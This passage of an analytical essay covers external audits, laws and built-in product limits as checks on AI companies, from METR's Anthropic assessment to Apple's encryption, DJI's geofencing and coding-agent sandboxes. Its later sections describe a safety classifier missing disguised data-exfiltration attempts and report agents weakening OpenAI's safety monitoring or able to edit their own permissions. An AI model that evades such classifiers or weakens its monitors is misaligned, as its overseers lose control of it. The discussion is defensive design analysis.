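METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR concluded that progress had probably sped up a lot, but the confidence interval was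 too wide to show whether the pace had at least doubled.

An inspector in Gujarat could compare a chimney reading with a legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify or refute cleanly, so it is premature to talk of "auditing" them. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she later read the November assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In its review of the August report, METR had said only that an earlier crossing was plausible.

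Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which is a reasonable concern. But the redactions prevent outsiders from judging how strong the case for rapid acceleration is. METR was allowed to say that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If it had not been allowed to disclose this, readers might have taken the public evidence for the whole case.

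A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. The reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), is dated December 4. In it, White, who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for the report, and he suggested that Congress use its power to demand the full version.

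Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises better terms in future. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data and details of how its models work, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The company compares this to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike METR, which is there at Anthropic's invitation, bank examiners report to an authority that can penalize the bank, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

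The audit's effect on Anthropic's conduct is uncertain. Three days before METR published, the company warned that it might soon exceed its threshold, and five days after publication it said that it had met the threshold. METR's work may have hurried that announcement. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and the dates would also fit pressure from securities law, which punishes companies that mislead investors about important facts.

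### Laws that make a company keep its word

METR had no power to penalize Anthropic for what it found. A legislature can penalize companies for breaking their own frameworks, without writing the safety rules itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does this most directly by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which could matter more than the fines because insiders are the most likely to know of a breach.

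New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. Late amendments made it similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and allows a fine of up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

The European Union can impose far larger penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies say. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice that most leading developers signed also calls for independent evaluators in many cases. A developer that drops a safeguard from its framework may still have to show the Commission that it is controlling the risk.

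Laws against deceptive business practices are older and broader. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and it has often used this power against companies that broke privacy promises. In 2012 Facebook settled such charges and agreed to independent privacy assessments every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. The period PwC examined included the months when Facebook learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order. The new order let the FTC approve and remove the assessor and barred the assessor from relying mainly on management's statements.

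The Facebook case shows that a broken promise can become very expensive, and that a company-hired assessor can miss the problem even under a government order. Promises about AI safety would be harder to enforce this way. The FTC would have to argue that people chose a chatbot partly because its maker had promised, for example, to protect its model weights. A company could reply that its policy had always allowed for changes.

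In February 2026 the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the case in which Gallagher and OpenAI read the framework's wording differently. Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If ambiguity turns out to be a good defense, the law will reward developers for writing vaguely, because a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to sue than one that promises specific safeguards by a certain date.

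Laws that enforce a company's own promises have a general weakness, which is that they discourage companies from making clear promises as well as from breaking them. California partly addresses this by requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects, such as how the developer sets thresholds and protects model weights, but it doesn't say how strict the thresholds must be.

### Payment, access, publication and penalties

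The cases differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| Case | Who chose and paid the checker | What the checker examined | Consequence of a bad finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, existing system | The plant | Emissions | Legal penalties | Widespread false reports |
| Gujarat, reformed system | A random draw and a central fund | Emissions, with repeat measurements | Legal penalties | Far fewer false reports, less pollution |
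| Responsible Care before 2005 | Mostly no outside checker | Nothing independently | No explicit sanction | Members improved more slowly than others |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | The company | Management systems | Possible loss of membership | No discernible average effect |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic chose METR, which took no payment | Internal data and interviews | Bad publicity | A clearer public record |

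Both of Gujarat's audit systems had penalties, but these did little good while plants paid their auditors and the auditors hid violations. METR, by contrast, could report candidly on what it saw, but no particular consequence followed. An effective audit probably needs both an independent auditor and someone able to act on the findings.

Publication seems to matter less where a regulator can act. Gujarat's auditors reported to the pollution board, and plants cut their emissions without any public scandal. AI companies have few regulators who receive and act on such reports, so accountability depends more on publication. If a government body could read METR's full evidence in confidence and require changes, Anthropic's redactions would matter much less.

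An evaluator can depend on a company for more than money. METR is funded by donations, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have given it access to models and let it use them for free. It also needs their permission to do this kind of work, so a company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back. METR's criticism in May suggests that this dependence hasn't silenced it. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which has a partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude. That makes Accenture's independence harder to establish, even though Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially.

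More companies will soon have to make these choices. In September 2026, AI companies pledged in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On December 3 the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

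The companies will therefore hire their auditors before those standards exist. At first the auditors may have little except each company's own policies to check against. Gujarat's experience suggests it would be better if a common fund paid the auditors and someone other than the companies assigned them. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified evaluators, but a government body could at least approve each company's choice, as the FTC now does for Facebook, and have a second team repeat part of the work.

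Even an excellent auditor can only check compliance with the current rules. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. A model that had crossed it would have broken no rule in the new policy, and an auditor checking the next day could correctly have reported compliance. SB 53 has the same gap, because it lets a developer change its framework first and justify the change afterwards.

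Auditors could cover some of this gap if their terms of engagement required it. They could compare each new framework with the last one, list every weakened commitment, and say whether the company had shown them evidence that the risk had fallen. If they did this before a change took effect, employees, customers and regulators would have time to object, though the company could still go ahead.

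## Limits built into the product

An audit can catch a company breaking its own rule, but a company can also design its product so that the rule is hard to break. GM's Super Cruise, for example, won't steer on a road that GM hasn't mapped, whatever the driver wants.

A limit built into a product is harder to drop than a policy, because the company has to re-engineer the product as well as change its mind, which takes time and usually involves more people. The line between the two is blurry, since whoever built a product can generally build a different one. GM can extend Super Cruise by adding roads to its map, while Waymo would have to redesign its cars to go back to relying on a driver.

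How much a built-in limit adds to a promise depends on who can change it, how long that takes and whether other people would notice. If one manager can remove the limit in a minute without anyone knowing, it is hardly stronger than a written policy. A change that takes months and affects every customer gives people a chance to object.

### Apple's encryption

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. To search the husband's iPhone, the FBI asked Apple for a version of the phone's operating system that would let investigators try passcodes by computer, without the usual protections against guessing. Apple refused. *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) called the software "too dangerous to create" and said the company had put customers' data "out of our own reach".

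Apple couldn't read the phone without a new tool, but it could have built one. Its privacy manager estimated that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, according to CIO's *Apple spells out what it would take to comply*. Government lawyers cited that estimate in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) to argue that Apple was "fully capable of complying". They were right about that, but Apple refused to build the tool.

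Whether Apple could have opened a given phone also depended on the owner's passcode. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, and a computer making ten guesses a second could try them all in 17 minutes. Trying every code of ten random letters and digits would take it more than two billion years, so the special software would have been useless against such a code.

The engineering still gave Apple a legal argument. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which courts can't use to impose an undue burden on a third party. Apple said the burden would grow, because it would have to adapt the software to each device and the government had already sought its help in at least 12 other cases. The Justice Department replied that the burden came from Apple's own "deliberate marketing decision" to make phones the government couldn't search. The courts never gave a final answer, because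 the department dropped the case on March 28, 2016, after someone else helped it unlock the phone, according to *US unlocks San Bernardino killer's iPhone* (McIntosh, 2016). An outsider may find a way around a product's limits even when its maker won't or can't remove them.

Apple's Advanced Data Protection comes much closer to a limit the company cannot break. With this optional feature for iCloud, Apple's online storage service, users' own devices create and keep the encryption keys. Apple never has them, so it can't hand over an account's contents even in response to a valid warrant.

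The British government responded by serving Apple with a secret order, called a technical capability notice, that required the company to keep the ability to read iCloud accounts. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature in the UK. It told customers that ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes, would lose the option of end-to-end encryption, while fifteen others, such as health data and saved passwords, would stay end-to-end encrypted. Apple also said it could not switch the feature off for existing users, who would have to do so themselves within a set period to keep their iCloud accounts.

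The design protected data that people had already encrypted, since Apple had no keys to give up, but it couldn't stop Apple from withdrawing the feature. It probably made the loosening visible, because Apple had no easy way to let the police in quietly and British users could see that an option had disappeared. They couldn't get an official explanation because the government refused for almost two years to confirm that the order existed.

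This was erosion under the definitions used here for AI companies, because Apple didn't suggest that the risk had fallen and even cited "the continuing rise of data breaches". But the pressure came from a legal order, which is harder to refuse than a customer's complaint.

The feature is still unavailable in Britain. Apple's first legal challenge ended after the government revised its order (Computer Weekly, *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*), and Apple began a second in the summer of 2026. On November 19 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the government had served the notice (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges have not decided whether the notice was lawful, and a hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

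The two disputes can't show why Apple held out in one and gave way in the other, because the laws and Apple's options were different. In 2016 Apple could comply only by building a tool that it thought would endanger every iPhone, while in 2025 it could apparently satisfy the order by withdrawing one feature in one country.

### DJI's flight zones

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, gave up a design limit without any legal order to do so. In 2013 it introduced geofencing, software that kept its drones from flying in places such as airports and prisons. No law required this. On January 13, 2025, the company replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can ignore. Pilots received the change by tapping "Update" in DJI's flight app, according to DJI (2025). Drones that the software had blocked from taking off near an airport could now do so, which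 shows that a software update could always have removed the limit.

DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight, and in over a decade they had not made geofencing compulsory. They had instead required drones to broadcast an identifying signal, called Remote ID. DJI also said its maps didn't always match those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot with instant FAA approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to unlock the drone, which delayed rescue teams as well as businesses.

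DJI could have addressed the complaints about maps and delays, which were reasonable, without removing the blocks. It could have adopted the FAA's maps, as it did anyway, and unlocked a drone automatically when the FAA approved the flight. Remote ID is only a partial substitute for the blocks because it helps the authorities find a pilot but doesn't keep the drone out of an airliner's path. DJI described its system as having "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool", which is hard to reconcile with software that stopped people from flying.

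Some earlier evidence suggested that warnings would be weaker. A study reported by AVweb compared drone flights with geofenced zones and found the zones "relatively ineffective" unless they restricted what the drone could do. Zones that only displayed a warning, or that pilots could easily override, did little to deter flights. DJI said that similar changes in Europe in 2024 had produced no evidence of increased risk, but it gave no figures.

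The old geofencing had gaps too. On January 9, 2025, four days before the change, a DJI drone hit a firefighting plane over a Los Angeles wildfire. According to DroneXL (2026), the geofencing had failed to keep the drone out of the restricted area. ASSURE's FAA-sponsored *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) used Remote ID signals to track flights in the year before the change, when DJI drones dominated the traffic. Near the airport in Terre Haute, Indiana, 99 of 376 flights went above the FAA's local height limit. The researchers could match only 121 of the 376 to an automated FAA approval, though some of the others may have had another kind of permission.

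ASSURE's researchers worried that removing the blocks would lead to more flights in protected airspace, but they had finished collecting data by the time the blocks were removed. The best public evidence since then is the FAA's count of drone sightings near airports, which rose from 327 in the first quarter of 2024 to 411 in the first quarter of 2025, according to The Debrief. Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, gives 320 for the first quarter of 2026, so the earlier rise is weak evidence that removing the blocks had an effect. He also gives 601 for the second quarter, compared with 617 a year earlier, so the near doubling in his headline is mostly seasonal.

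If removing the blocks had caused a large increase in dangerous flights, the increase should have lasted and probably grown as more drone users installed the update. The figures show no such trend. But they are a crude measure, because they depend on how many people fly drones and how often pilots report them, and they don't separate DJI's drones from others. A small increase in the most dangerous flights could easily go unnoticed.

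DJI's decision looks more like erosion than revision, because the company published no evidence that the blocks were unnecessary. Judging by the later figures, either the decision did less harm than critics feared or the blocks had prevented less than people assumed.

### Sandboxes and hard denials

A coding agent's nearest equivalent to a no-fly zone is a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. When the operating system enforces the boundary, as it does for Codex, nothing has to judge whether a command is dangerous or what the user meant. If an agent in a sandbox without internet access tries to upload a password to a website, the upload fails. The agent can still ruin whatever is inside the boundary, including the project.

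Many useful tasks require an agent to reach outside the sandbox, for example to download a software library, query a company database or start a program elsewhere on the computer. Someone has to configure the sandbox for each of these, which is why Anthropic calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance". A user who has to keep changing the settings may turn the sandbox off altogether.

A weaker limit can prevent more accidents than a stronger one if more users keep it on. In a hypothetical example, a sandbox would prevent 95% of serious accidents but only 30% of users keep it on, while an automated check would prevent 80% and 90% of users keep it on. If accidents are equally likely for all users, the sandbox prevents about 29% of them and the check prevents 72%. A designer who measures only how well a limit works when it is on will miss this difference.

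Auto mode has limits called hard denials. Its classifier usually allows a risky action if the user has clearly asked for it, but Anthropic designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Organizations can add their own rules, which apply even if an employee asks for an exception.

A hard denial works only if a model recognizes the forbidden action. In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, many of them disguised, and it missed 5.7%. A sandbox with no network connection would have stopped all 1,000. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, so an agent would get at least three tries. If each try had an independent 5.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 16%. Anthropic has since added the hard denials and given the classifier more information about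 where data is going, so the current miss rate may be lower.

The user can also get around a hard denial by running the command personally or by switching to another mode with one keyboard shortcut. That is reasonable, because the rule is there to restrain the agent and people sometimes have good reasons to send their own code somewhere. But according to Anthropic, the very broad permissions that auto mode suspends apply again as soon as the user leaves it. Someone who switches modes to allow a single upload could therefore unintentionally let the agent run any Python program without asking.

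An agent may be able to change its own limits. Anthropic's default rules require the classifier to block an agent from modifying its own permission settings, but this again depends on the classifier detecting the attempt. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described agents weakening its safety monitoring after routine instructions, so a limit the system can alter is weaker than it looks. Storing these settings where the agent's account can't write would be safer.

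| Limit | Who can change it | How long it takes | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on a personal computer | The user | Usually seconds or minutes | Probably nobody else |
| Hard denial in auto mode | The user, by leaving the mode, or Anthropic, by an update | One keyboard shortcut, or one update | Perhaps an employer that keeps logs |
| Default mode set by an employer | The employer's administrators | Probably minutes | Employees, when their sessions start differently |
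| OpenAI's cloud-only deployment | OpenAI and the Pentagon, by agreement | Unknown, since OpenAI might have to adapt its models to other hardware | Few outsiders, because the work is classified |

### Cloud-only deployment and autonomous weapons

OpenAI makes the strongest claim for a design limit on military AI. Under its Pentagon agreement, its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" (computers at the point of use, such as one inside a drone). OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment" and that the agreement therefore would not permit them.

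A model that runs only in the cloud can't control a weapon that has to work without a connection. Armies jam each other's radio signals, and a drone that loses its link can't reach the model. Running the model in the cloud also means the Pentagon has no copy to alter or to keep using after the contract ends. OpenAI can update its safety systems or cut off access, whereas Anthropic could not switch off the models it had already delivered.

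But an autonomous weapon can use a model that runs in the cloud. A drone with a working link could send pictures to the model, receive a target and attack without any person's approval. If an answer took two seconds, a drone flying at 30 meters a second would travel 60 meters before receiving it. That delay would be too long for steering around a tree but unimportant for choosing which building to hit. The cloud model could also select targets in advance and leave the flying to simple software on board. In either case, an OpenAI model would have made the decision to kill, which the company's red line is meant to prevent, even though the model never ran on the weapon.

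Cloud-only deployment rules out some autonomous weapons, but preventing the rest depends on the contract and on monitoring. The contract helps only where existing rules require human control. Monitoring could help more, but a request to find trucks in a photograph looks much the same whether an analyst or a weapon will use the answer. OpenAI might notice a pattern, such as hundreds of requests sent too quickly for a person to have read the replies, but it would still need to know what the Pentagon had connected to its model.

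OpenAI could adopt a stricter design that accepts requests only from a list of approved programs that display the answer to a person and have no link to a weapon's controls. Someone could still copy the answer into another system, but an automatic attack would require a deliberate workaround. OpenAI doesn't mention such a list in its published account, though the classified arrangements may include one.

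Staying in the cloud is closer to "will not" than to "cannot", because OpenAI has the models and could agree to supply them for other hardware. Doing so would take some engineering and a new agreement, and the public might never hear of it.

### What design limits cost

The more firmly a design rules something out, the more legitimate uses it also rules out. When Apple can't read iCloud accounts, it can't search them for images of child abuse, so any check would have to happen on the user's device before encryption. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it the next year after criticism, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*.

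A British government spokesperson told Martin that decisions about public safety belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The Pentagon said much the same about Anthropic, but encryption is a harder case because a company can waive a contract term for one emergency, while a judge with an excellent reason to open one encrypted account has no way to do it. Apple argues that a tool for opening one phone could open any number of them, and that criminals would use other encryption. Both sides have a point, since making exceptions impossible makes the protection believable but also makes a mistake in the design hard to correct.

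A mistake in software also affects everyone who uses it. Where DJI's maps didn't match the FAA's, the mismatch affected every pilot in the area, including those who had permission to fly. A hard denial could similarly stop a programmer from publishing code that was meant to be public. The programmer can leave auto mode, but then loses its other protections.

People can also switch to a product with fewer limits. DJI's competitors didn't have to block flights, because the FAA doesn't require geofencing (Hunterbrook Media, *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*). No good public evidence shows how many pilots changed brands for this reason. Users of coding agents can often remove limits by changing a setting in the same program. Anthropic says engineers at Gusto were moving toward bypassing permission checks entirely before the company adopted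 auto mode.

Designers can reduce these problems by making exceptions quick but narrow, and by having someone other than the user approve them. If DJI had let the FAA's approval system unlock a drone for one flight, rescue teams would not have had to wait and the blocks could have stayed in place for everyone else. A coding agent could handle a hard denial similarly. A colleague would approve one upload to one destination, the program would record it, and the rest of auto mode would stay on. This wouldn't suit a programmer working alone, but many people with access to valuable secrets work for companies that could easily require it.
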